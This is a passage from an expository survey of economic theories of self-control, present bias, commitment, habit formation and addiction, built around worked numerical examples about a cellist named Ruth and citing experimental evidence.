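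Psychologists disagree about whether resisting temptation is costly in this way. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* reports that people who tend to avoid mentally demanding tasks also have weaker self-control, and treats this as support for dual-self models. But *Can we have a second helping*, a preregistered replication of research on the brain mechanisms of self-control, favours explanations in which a person compares the values of her options, or controls herself automatically and without effort, with no struggle between two systems.

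### How many selves?

Ruth could have more than two rankings. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proved in 2002 that enough rankings can explain any choices, if the analyst may choose which ranking applies to each menu. If there are n options and Ruth picks one from each menu, n − 1 rankings are enough.

To see why, we take an option that Ruth does not choose from the full set, say practising. For each other option, we write down a ranking that puts it first and practising second. When she chooses something other than practising, we can attribute the choice to the ranking with that option on top. When she chooses practising, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, so we can attribute the choice to a ranking with a missing option on top.

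With three options, Ruth can choose from the menus in 24 ways. Only 6 of these fit a single ranking, but each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. A model with two selves and no rule about which self chooses from each menu therefore makes no predictions in this case.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, keep two rankings and restrict how control can pass between them. Under one of their rules, control may switch as the menu grows, but adding more options can't switch it back. The rule might describe someone who makes simple choices quickly and thinks harder about complicated ones. Suppose Ruth practises when the alternative is a walk, walks when videos are available too, and practises again when she could also tidy the flat. No single ranking can explain either change, so control must have switched twice, which the rule forbids. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that a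 person's choices fit the rule exactly when they contain no double reversal of this kind.

They also consider a rule under which the same ranking decides every choice between two options. This rule excludes cyclic preferences, such as preferring practising to walking, walking to videos and videos to practising, which the first rule allows. Under a third rule, each self ranks the other's favourite, and the self whose favourite is ranked higher makes the choice. Other models of inner conflict fit none of these rules. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi construct a person who eliminates options by one criterion and chooses from the rest by another, and whose choices would need three rankings to explain.

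Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, allow choices to be random and limit the second self in a different way. With probability a, a deliberate system picks the best option. Otherwise an automatic system picks each option with a probability proportional to its pull, m. The chance of choosing x from menu A is therefore

P(x | A) = (1 − a) × m(x) / Σ m(y) + a × [1 if x is the best option in A, 0 if not].

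Suppose the deliberate system ranks practising first, a walk second and videos last, with a = 0.6, and the pulls are 1, 1 and 2. Ruth then practises on 70 per cent of evenings, walks on 10 per cent and watches videos on 20 per cent.

An observer can recover the value of a from such percentages. If practising is the best option, only the automatic system chooses the other two, so videos must have twice the pull of a walk. When practising is unavailable, the automatic system on its own would choose videos two-thirds of the time, but Ruth chooses them only 27 per cent of the time, which is 40 per cent of two-thirds. The automatic system must therefore be in control on 40 per cent of evenings. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover the deliberate ranking and the pulls as well.

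The model also reduces the duplicate problem that affects logit. When Ruth chooses between practising and a video app, the model predicts she will practise on 73 per cent of evenings. Adding an identical app lowers that to 68 per cent, whereas a logit model starting from the same 73 per cent would predict 58. On an existing set of choices between earlier and later rewards, Masatlioglu and Vu's model fitted better than logit and three of its rivals. But the better fit isn't good evidence that people have two systems, because the same formula describes someone who remembers her best option with probability a and otherwise guesses, or who follows a recommendation with probability a.

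### Ranking menus

The menu approach does not require a second self. In the standard theory, a menu is as good as its best option, so combining two menus is exactly as good as having the better one. In 1979 David Kreps relaxed this to allow a preference for flexibility, where adding options never makes a menu worse and two menus combined may be better than either alone. He showed that, under one further condition, a person with such preferences behaves as if she were unsure what she will want later.

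Suppose Ruth doesn't know in the morning whether her wrist will hurt. If it is fine, practising will be worth 4 and a walk 2. If it is sore, practising will be worth 0 and a walk 3. With even odds, the menu {practise} is worth 2 and {walk} is worth 2.5. The menu {practise, walk} is worth 3.5, because she can choose after she finds out how her wrist feels.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow a larger menu to be worse. Their central axiom is set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu A ∪ B must lie between them:

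A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Adding B's options to A may harm Ruth by tempting her, but having A's options as well can't make her worse off than having B alone. Together with more standard axioms, including one about lotteries, this implies that she values a menu at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with both maximums taken over A.

The function u gives the value of each option when it is the only one available, and v gives how tempting it is. (The letter v no longer stands for watching videos.) Ruth will later choose the option with the highest u + v, and she loses utility equal to the highest v on the menu minus the v of what she chooses. Suppose practising has u = 4 and v = 0, while videos have u = 1 and either v = 2 or, when the temptation is stronger, v = 5.

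| Menu | Videos have v = 2 | Videos have v = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| {practise} | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| {practise, videos} | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| {videos} | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

When v is 2, Ruth practises even if videos are available, but resisting them lowers her utility by 2 units. She would give up as much as 2 units to remove an option she is not going to choose. When v is 5, she watches the videos, and having both options is no better than having only videos. As lecture notes from Columbia University explain, the formula covers both reasons for wanting a smaller menu, avoiding a bad choice and avoiding the effort of making a good one.

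The linear version of Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model becomes Gul and Pesendorfer's formula if u is the long-run self's value for each option before subtracting the disutility of self-control, and v is γ times the option's immediate pleasure. We therefore can't tell from Ruth's choices of menus whether she has two selves or one self who dislikes temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer's version is more general in one respect, because what tempts Ruth need not give her pleasure.

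If we think of Ruth as several selves, we have to decide whose preferences count towards her welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, present their model as a time-consistent alternative to theories in which a person's preferences reverse. In their model, Ruth has one ranking of menus, which already includes the disutility of resisting temptation. An observer can detect that disutility only from her choices between menus, and Chambers and colleagues show that their method for recovering preferences extends to such choices.

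Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that set betweenness is too restrictive, partly because people may not know what will tempt them. Suppose that each evening either videos or games will tempt Ruth, with equal probability, and that resisting the temptation lowers her utility by 2. If practising gives her a utility of 4, then {practise, videos} is worth 3 on average, and so is {practise, games}. But {practise, videos, games} is worth only 2, because something on it will always tempt her. The combined menu is worse than either of the smaller menus, which set betweenness forbids.

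### Commitment against flexibility

Ruth may be unsure what she will need and also expect temptation. A smaller menu protects her from temptation but makes it harder to respond to what she later learns she needs. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this trade-off for a saver in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). The saver decides which combinations of spending and saving she will allow herself before she learns how urgently she needs to spend.

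Suppose Ruth has £100 to divide between spending and saving. She judges in advance that she should spend £33 in a quiet month and £50 in an expensive one. These amounts maximise n ln(c) + ln(100 − c), where c is the amount she spends and n is her need, which is 0.5 in a quiet month and 1 in an expensive one. When the time comes to spend, present bias halves the weight she gives to savings, so she would spend £50 in a quiet month and £67 in an expensive one. She can't solve this by allowing herself to spend more only in expensive months, because in a quiet month she would be tempted to claim that it was expensive.

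A rule that she must save at least £50 helps her in expensive months and never stops her from doing something she would have approved of in advance. A stricter rule reduces her overspending in quiet months but leaves her short in expensive ones. If the two kinds of month are equally likely, the best single limit on her spending is about £43.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos prove that the best plan in their model always includes a minimum level of savings. They also identify the conditions under which this minimum is enough. Outside those conditions, a person may do better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts of spending. Their result helps explain why someone who fears temptation might still refuse a very strict savings plan.

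### Who pays for commitment?

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported the best-known field test in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a new savings account. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 people, or 28 per cent, opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

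The account was offered at random, so it is fairly clear that it increased saving at the bank, but less clear why people wanted it. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to accept, which fits a fear of temptation. But a locked account also protects money from relatives who ask for it. It is equally hard to tell why 72 per cent declined. They may have expected no temptation, failed to foresee it or wanted to keep their money available.

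Séverine Toussaert designed a laboratory experiment to separate the effort of resisting temptation from the fear of giving in. In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control through Menu Choices* (2018), participants worked on a tedious task during which some could read a story. Before starting, they ranked menus with and without access to the story. Toussaert then assigned each person a menu by a random procedure, so some people who preferred not to have the choice faced it anyway.

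Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked having no access to the story first, having a choice second, and having to read it third. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, someone with this ranking expects to resist temptation, but with effort. Almost all of these participants did resist when they faced the choice, which a theory in which people restrict themselves only because they expect to give in can't easily explain. Some of the rankings could still be noise, since a person who ordered the three menus at random would produce this one time in six. But noise is less likely to explain most of the result, because people behaved as they had predicted.

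*Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), by Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, gives a stronger reason for caution. They offered commitment contracts to 1,248 members of a gym. A participant might choose, for example, between receiving $80 unconditionally and $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer has no financial advantage, so anyone who takes it seems to want the pressure to go. Many people took such contracts, which increased attendance.

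The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if people went to the gym less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to think of a temptation that would make the same person want both, so much of the demand probably came from confusion or noise. In a logit model, a person still accepts a contract 38 per cent of the time when accepting is worse by half a unit of V. When Carrera and colleagues gave some participants information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, demand for the contracts fell. It should have risen if people were accepting the contracts because they knew they had such problems.

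Experiments can also fail to detect temptation. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, asked workers to divide a tedious workload between two weeks. They strongly tended to put off work when their choice was certain to take effect, but showed no significant tendency to do so when each choice had only a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. Many experiments use that kind of lottery to pick which decision counts. Researchers measuring demand for commitment should therefore make the tempting choice real and immediate. They should also offer the opposite commitment to see how many people accept both.

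## Preferences that reverse as the moment of choice approaches

Ruth could plan to practise but then watch videos instead, even if she has only one self and her enjoyment of each activity never changes. This can happen just because she cares less about payoffs that are further away and her impatience follows a certain pattern. We can describe this pattern with a discount function f(D), the weight she gives today to a payoff D days away, where f(0) = 1.

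### Why a constant discount factor keeps a plan intact

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best plan for spending a fixed sum will still want to follow it later, if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose that in 1956 a man has £100 to divide between 1957 and 1958, and gets utility ln(c) from spending £c in a year. His best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights he gives the two years. If each year of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.81, and he plans to spend £53 in 1957. When 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.9, and he still wants to spend £53.

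Now suppose he gives a weight of 1 to the current year, 0.6 to the next and 0.5 to the one after. In 1956 he plans to spend £55 in 1957. When 1957 arrives, its weight is 1 and the weight for 1958 is 0.6, so he wants to spend about £63.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects how he divides the money. As time passes, both delays shrink by the same amount, so he will still prefer his original plan if f(D + 1)/f(D) is the same for every D. If we call this ratio δ, then f(1) = δ, f(2) = δ² and in general f(D) = δ^D. Strotz proved that this form, exponential discounting, is the only one under which a person will always confirm earlier plans. A person with a low δ is very impatient, but she is equally impatient about every pair of neighbouring dates, so her preferences never reverse.

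The argument concerns weights that depend on delay. Someone may also give champagne extra weight on 26 September because it is his birthday. That extra weight depends on the calendar date, not on the delay, so it stays the same as the date approaches and gives him no reason to change his plan.

### Hyperbolic and β–δ discounting

Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay D by f(D) = 1/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and Ruth can have either 10 units of utility on Saturday or 15 on Sunday. On the Monday before, the two are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and 15/7 ≈ 2.1, so she prefers to wait for Sunday. On Saturday they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the 10.

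Economists more often use a simpler form, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson made popular in 1997. A person at date t values her present and future utilities at

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …).

This is exponential discounting when β is 1, and she has present bias when β is below 1. The table shows how much weight each form gives to a payoff relative to a payoff one day earlier.

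| Earlier payoff arrives | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | β–δ, β = ½ and δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tomorrow | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| In ten days | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Suppose practising gives Ruth a utility of −4 on the day, because it is hard work, and 6 the day after, because she plays better. Let β be ½ and δ be 1. A day ahead, both utilities are in the future and are discounted by β, so practising is worth ½(−4 + 6) = 1 and she plans to do it. On the day itself, only the 6 is discounted, so practising is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1 and she skips it. This mismatch between plan and action is called dynamic inconsistency.

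*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, a person with δ = 1 compares 7 with 8β, so she puts the work off if β is below 0.875.

### Knowing your own bias

How Ruth responds to her present bias depends on whether she expects it. A naive person believes that from tomorrow on she will have no present bias. A sophisticated person knows what her future β will be, works out what she will do, and chooses her best action given that. Strotz called this consistent planning. He thought people would often prefer to commit themselves in advance, but that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities usually prevents this.

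O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two types over four Saturdays on which a cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Suppose Ruth must miss one film to write a report, which brings the same later reward whenever she writes it. Without present bias, she would miss the first film. If she is naive and β is ½, missing the film worth 5 next week feels like losing only 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would lose now, so she waits. The next week she waits again, because half of 8 is less than 5. On the third Saturday half of 13 is less than 8, so she waits once more and has to miss the best film.

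If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off, so waiting on the second would mean missing the film worth 13. On the second Saturday that loss feels like 6.5, so she would rather miss that day's film, worth 5, and write the report then. Knowing this, she can safely see the first film.

Sophistication is harmful when the pleasure comes first. Suppose Ruth instead has a coupon for one of the four films. Without present bias, she would wait for the last. If she is naive, she plans to wait too, but on the third Saturday a film worth 8 beats half of 13, and she uses the coupon. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so she has less reason to wait on the second. She would compare 5 with half of 8 and go. Foreseeing that as well, she compares 3 with half of 5 on the first Saturday and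 sees the worst film.

Sophistication can also make people finish early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and would choose Saturday if she had no present bias. She knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, and an observer would see no sign of procrastination.

Most people are probably between fully naive and fully sophisticated. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, works through the report example for a partially naive person, whose β is ½ but who expects a higher value, β̂. If β̂ is at least 0.625, she behaves like a fully naive person and writes the report on the last Saturday. If it is 0.62, she writes it on the first, because she expects that if she waited, she wouldn't write it until the third. Below about 0.615, she writes it on the second. A small change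 in her belief about β, from 0.62 to 0.625, can delay the report by three weeks.

Sarver also shows that even slight naivety can be harmful. Suppose Ruth's β is 0.9, she thinks it will be 0.92, and she has an hour-long chore that grows by 10 per cent each week she leaves it. Next week's chore feels 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as bad as today's, so she prefers to wait a week. She expects to do it then, because with a β of 0.92 waiting another week would feel slightly worse than acting. She makes the same mistake every week. If the deadline is in week 30, the chore will take her nearly 16 hours by then.

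O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that if there is a limit on how large each cost and reward can be, a small present bias can cause severe losses only for naive people when costs come first, and only for sophisticated people when rewards come first. They measure these losses from a long-run view that weights all dates equally, a standard that is open to dispute.

### Plans that an observer never sees

An analyst who has only a record of what Ruth did can't compare it with what Ruth planned. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) examine how much can be learned from such a record. They start from a test proposed by Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021), which checks whether a consumer's spending satisfies the first-order conditions for a sophisticated β–δ consumer's optimal choices.

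Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that some spending patterns satisfy these equations even though no sophisticated β–δ consumer would choose them. In a three-period version, every pattern with some spending in each period passes the test if interest rates are positive and higher between the first two periods than between the last two. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that people are sophisticated β–δ consumers.

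The analyst can learn more by observing the same person choose from several sets of options. Echenique and Tserenjigmid derive separate conditions for naive and sophisticated people, each ruling out certain cycles in the preferences their choices reveal. Both types choose what they like best when the last decision arrives, so those choices should fit one ranking. In earlier choices, a sophisticated person compares what she will end up with, while a naive person compares plans that she may not follow.

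In the cinema examples, for instance, the sophisticated coupon holder sees the first film. If the cinema cancels the third film, the second no longer beats waiting, because 5 is less than half of 13, so she waits for the fourth. The naive report writer waits until the fourth Saturday, but if only the first and fourth were possible, she would write the report on the first, because 3 is less than half of 13. In both cases, removing dates the person did not choose changes the choice, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

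O'Donoghue and Rabin call behaviour that no time-consistent preferences can explain a "smoking gun". The usual example is paying for commitment, but a naive person sees no need for it, so violations of the weak axiom of revealed preference are especially useful for detecting naivety. These violations do not prove present bias by themselves, since a convex cost of self-control can also produce them.

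### How large is present bias?

Experimenters can observe people's plans by asking for them. In a convex time budget, a participant divides a reward or a workload between an earlier and a later date, at several exchange rates. If she decides once in advance and again when the earlier date arrives, experimenters can estimate β from the change in her answers.

Many of these experiments have used money, which is a poor substitute for the utility in the formula. Someone who receives £20 today can spend it later, and someone who must wait for it may have savings to spend. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger therefore ran such an experiment in 2015 with both money and tedious tasks, which participants had to do on the scheduled day. They found very little present bias over money and considerably more over work.

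Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from 28 articles. The average β was about 0.95, with values close to 1 for money and around 0.9 for effort. They also found signs of modest selective reporting in favour of present bias. Less precise estimates of β tended to be lower, whereas they should scatter evenly around the precise ones if researchers reported every result. The pattern was stronger for effort, where a standard error 0.05 larger went with a β about 0.10 lower.

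Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, report stronger present bias.

| Average β | Money | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, before correction | 0.98–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 (effort) |
| Imai and colleagues, after correction | 0.94–1.01 | 0.90–0.99 (effort) |
| Cheung and colleagues | 0.94 (corrected) | 0.75 (all non-monetary) |

The corrected range for effort is wide because the three correction methods disagree. Two give 0.90 and 0.93, while the third gives 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. All three rely on only nine studies. Cheung and colleagues found no selective reporting for non-monetary rewards. Their figure is lower partly because it includes real consumption, for which they find more present bias than for effort.

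*Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports strong present bias for money as well as food in an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students. In the working-paper version, Cheung et al. (2020) report that students took 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food on the earlier date when they decided on that day rather than in advance. Cheung et al. suggest that the better-off participants in other studies may have had less trouble with self-control. Poorer students may also spend money as soon as they get it, which would make it a better stand-in for consumption.

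Measured present bias also depends on how soon the "immediate" payment arrives. Imai and colleagues found more present bias when participants received this payment by the end of the session than when they received it later that day. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced the bias. An experiment that pays people in the evening for a choice they made at noon may therefore miss much of the bias.

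These averages are well above the β of ½ in Ruth's example. She skips a practice that costs 4 and yields 6 only if β is below two-thirds. With a β of 0.9, she would skip it only if the benefit were below about 4.4. A typical bias should therefore reverse close decisions but few others. Even so, in the growing chore example, a naive person with a β of 0.9 can still lose a lot by repeating a small mistake.

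Researchers know less about naivety. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin estimated it in 2019 by asking people to predict how much work they would later choose to do and comparing these predictions with their actual choices. Cerrone et al. (2026) object that this method assumes people have the same present bias, and the same awareness of it, for money as for effort. The evidence that the bias differs between the two makes that assumption doubtful.

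### Uncertainty instead of taste

A person's preferences might also reverse because later payoffs are uncertain. Dasgupta and Maskin (2004), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, consider a blackbird waiting for fruit that crows may eat first. If the risk of crows is constant and the bird knows how large it is, the bird should discount exponentially. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a bird unsure of the risk should be more patient about distant rewards. A choice between two distant rewards matters only if both survive until the earlier date, and their survival would suggest that crows are rare.

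Sozou's argument explains why people may be more patient in a choice between distant dates than in a separate choice between near ones, but it can't explain why someone reverses a single plan as time passes. Each day without crows is evidence that waiting is safe, so the bird should become more patient.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain these reversals by the possibility that rewards arrive early. Suppose a bird is choosing between raspberries, which are worth 10 and will be ripe by day 3, and blackberries, which are worth 13 and will be ripe by day 5. At the start, each fruit has a 15 per cent chance of ripening on each earlier day, and crows have a 20 per cent chance each day of taking it. The blackberries are then worth 6.3 on average and the raspberries 5.7, so the bird waits by the blackberries. If nothing has ripened after two days, the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening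 early, and the raspberries will be ripe the next day. The raspberries are now worth 8 on average and the blackberries 7.8, so the bird switches.

This reversal is consistent, because the bird has learned something and gains by switching. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that evolution could have turned such a policy into an urge, which then misleads people when the dates are fixed. Their theory explains where present bias might come from, but someone who gives in to the urge when the dates are fixed is still inconsistent.

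Present bias may also partly reflect a preference for certainty, since any delay leaves time for something to go wrong. Reddinger describes a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma with hypothetical money. When payment was certain, 82 per cent of participants preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When every payment had only a one-in-two chance of arriving, the figures were 39 and 33 per cent, so most of the bias disappeared. Reddinger's own workload experiment fits this pattern, with an estimated β of 0.58 for choices that were certain to count and 1.01 for those that probably would not.

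These results fit a preference for immediate rewards that weakens when the rewards are uncertain, but they also fit a preference for certainty that only immediate rewards can satisfy. Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation is easier to distinguish from present bias. The blackbird would refuse to commit to waiting for the blackberries, because it benefits from being free to switch, whereas a person who foresees her own present bias might pay to commit herself.

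## Preferences that change with past choices and present states

Present bias can reverse Ruth's plans even if she enjoys the cello as much in March as in January. But her enjoyment may also change. She may like the cello more after months of practice, and she may find an evening without videos dull after months of watching them. Economists disagree about whether this counts as a change in her preferences.

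### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On their account, Ruth listens to music to produce what they call music appreciation, which takes both time and skill. Listening also builds her skill, which is a form of "consumption capital". As this capital grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, so she consumes more of it even though her taste for it stays the same.

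Suppose the time Ruth needs for a unit of appreciation falls from 60 minutes to 30. If she goes from one unit a week to three, her weekly listening rises from 60 minutes to 90. If she goes only to one and a half, it falls to 45. Her listening therefore grows with experience only if her demand for appreciation rises enough to outweigh the time saved on each unit.

With heroin the effect is the opposite, because using the drug destroys capital. Suppose a unit of euphoria once took one dose and now takes two. A user who cuts down from ten units of euphoria to seven still takes more heroin, 14 doses instead of ten. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost, whereas most people assume that addiction causes the insensitivity.

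Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. They reply that it changes what buyers believe, correctly or not, about what a product will do for them. An advert that convinces Ruth a coat will impress people makes the coat seem a cheaper source of prestige, which she already wanted.

An article in Mises Daily, published by a free-market institute, objects that this rules out changes in taste by definition, since anything we would normally call a change in taste becomes a change in capital. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. The thesis does encourage economists to look for causes. For example, it suggests that older people adapt less to a new environment because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills, and we can test that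 without assuming they are set in their ways. But we can observe "euphoric capital" only through the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### The habit stock

Robert Pollak in 1970 and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1971 took the opposite approach and let past consumption change tastes. Models of this kind usually keep track of a habit stock S, a running total of past consumption that loses a fraction d each period:

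S_{t+1} = (1 − d)S_t + c_t.

If d is ½ and Ruth starts with no habit and watches one hour of videos a day, S is 1 after the first day, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it approaches 2. At 2, S loses one unit a day and gains one. If she then stops watching, S halves every day.

Suppose Ruth has £100 to spend on concerts over two months. Her utility each month is ln(c − S/2), where c is her spending that month and S is her spending the month before, because she gets used to half of what she has been spending. She starts with no habit, so S is zero in the first month. Each pound she spends this month means she needs an extra 50p next month to feel equally well off, so its full cost is £1.50. If she foresees this, her best plan is to spend about £33 this month and £67 next month. If she ignores it, she plans to spend £50 in each month, and then enjoys the second month less than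 she expected.

Spinnewyn (1981) showed that this method works generally. If a consumer foresees her habits, we can replace the model with one that has no habits by adding to the price of each purchase the cost of the future consumption it induces, and adjusting her wealth to match. *An Isomorphism between Asset Pricing Models with and without Linear Habit Formation* provides a similar translation for models of investment.

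The two views therefore predict the same choices if they are given the same utility function of c and S and the same assumption about foresight. Stigler and Becker could say that Ruth has a constant taste for spending above what she is used to, and that her habit makes this more expensive. Pollak could say that she has acquired a taste for concerts. Both would predict £33 and £67 if they assumed that she foresees the habit.

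In practice they made different assumptions. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) classify Pollak's and von Weizsäcker's models as myopic and propose a test based on future prices. Suppose Ruth learns that concerts will cost 50 per cent more next month. If she foresees her habit, she cuts this month's spending from £33 to £29, because the habit will be more expensive to maintain. If she ignores her habit, she still spends £50 this month.

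Even this test does not rule out some explanations. Ruth might cut back now because she enjoys a concert less when she has few others to look forward to. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) shows that without further assumptions about utility, no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish foreseen habits from this kind of anticipation.

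If tastes follow consumption, a person may have no stable ranking in the long run. Von Weizsäcker conjectured in 1971 that such a ranking exists, but Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976) gave a counterexample. In response, von Weizsäcker's *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) restricts how tastes can change by assuming that people value what they have more than they would if they were used to something else.

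Suppose Ruth could play in either of two orchestras, each worth 3 to her. If familiarity adds 1, she stays in the one she is in. If familiarity subtracts 1, she always prefers the other, so she could move back and forth indefinitely and regard every move as an improvement. Von Weizsäcker proves that under his condition and some technical ones, a series of improvements never returns to its starting point, and that these improvements define one long-run ranking. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he makes the stronger claim that welfare economics is possible with changing tastes only if preferences are adaptive. Real tastes need not be adaptive. *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing* (Day, 1986) shows that tastes shaped by experience may never settle down, even when nothing else in the economy changes.

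### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy use the habit stock to explain addiction. In their model, a larger stock of past use increases the value of using a bit more today. If the habit is harmful, a larger stock also lowers the person's overall utility or earnings. She foresees both effects and chooses the best plan given how much she cares about the future.

A person is potentially addicted if using more today leads her to use more later. For this to happen, past use must increase her desire by more than the future damage she takes into account, because a larger stock of past use also makes further use more damaging. This is more likely if she discounts the future heavily, or if the stock fades quickly, because the damage fades with it.

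In a strong addiction, small differences in the starting stock can have large effects on later use. Suppose d is ½ and a person's best choice each day is c = 0.8S − 0.6, or nothing if that is negative. Someone with a stock of exactly 2 uses one unit a day, and her stock stays at 2. If she starts at 2.2 instead, she uses 1.16 units and her stock rises to 2.26, so she uses more the next day. After a week she is using two units a day. Someone who starts at 1.8 uses a little less each day and has stopped within a week. Becker and Murphy call the balance point of 2 an unstable steady state. In a more realistic version of the model, use eventually levels off at a high rate, so most people end up using either a lot or nothing. Becker and Murphy point out that cigarette and cocaine use fit this pattern, while the distribution of drinking is more continuous.

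A temporary event can therefore cause a lasting addiction by pushing someone past the balance point. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who started using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War, although most of them stopped after returning home. The same mechanism explains why people tend to end strong addictions abruptly. Using less today reduces tomorrow's desire, and this effect is larger for stronger addictions. The model also predicts that a permanent price rise will reduce use more than a brief police crackdown, and that the effect of the price rise will grow over time.

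Evidence on smoking gives the theory partial support. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34 per cent lower 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The drop shows that many smokers cared about their future health, but it doesn't show that they had foreseen how smoking would change their desire to smoke. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

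Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi tested the prediction about future prices more directly in 2001. They found that smoking fell after American states enacted a tax rise but before it took effect. Smokers were evidently looking ahead, but Gruber and Kőszegi showed that a smoker with present bias would also look ahead. Studies that look for the same effect in national sales figures are less reliable. In 2004, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard method to other goods and found that milk appeared to be rationally addictive.

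The theory is less able to explain people who try to stop themselves. Becker and Murphy's addict may be unhappy, for instance because a divorce led her to drink, but she would be even unhappier if someone stopped her from drinking. She is following a consistent plan, so she has no reason to pay to restrict her later choices.

### Hunger, craving and projection bias

Ruth's habit stock changes slowly and depends on what she does, but other influences on her preferences can change within an hour. In 1996 George Loewenstein used the term "visceral factors" for states such as hunger, pain, sexual desire and drug craving, which make some things much more attractive and crowd out other goals. We can represent them by writing utility as u(c, θ), where θ is the person's preference state. Hunger changes Ruth's θ and makes food worth more to her. The function u need not change, so a defender of fixed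 tastes can accept all this.

A more serious problem for the standard theory is that people are bad at predicting how they will feel in another state. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. If Ruth is in state θ′ and tries to predict her utility in state θ, their formula gives her prediction as

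ũ(c, θ | θ′) = (1 − α)u(c, θ) + αu(c, θ′).

Here α is the strength of the bias. If it is 0, she predicts correctly. If it is 1, she expects her tastes to stay exactly as they are, as in the myopic models of habit. In the concert example, the bias has this effect:

| Strength of the bias | This month | Planned for next month |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | £33 | £67 |
| α = 0.5 | £39 | £61 |
| α = 1 | £50 | £50 |

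Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either at a time of day when they would probably be hungry or just after lunch, when they would not. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

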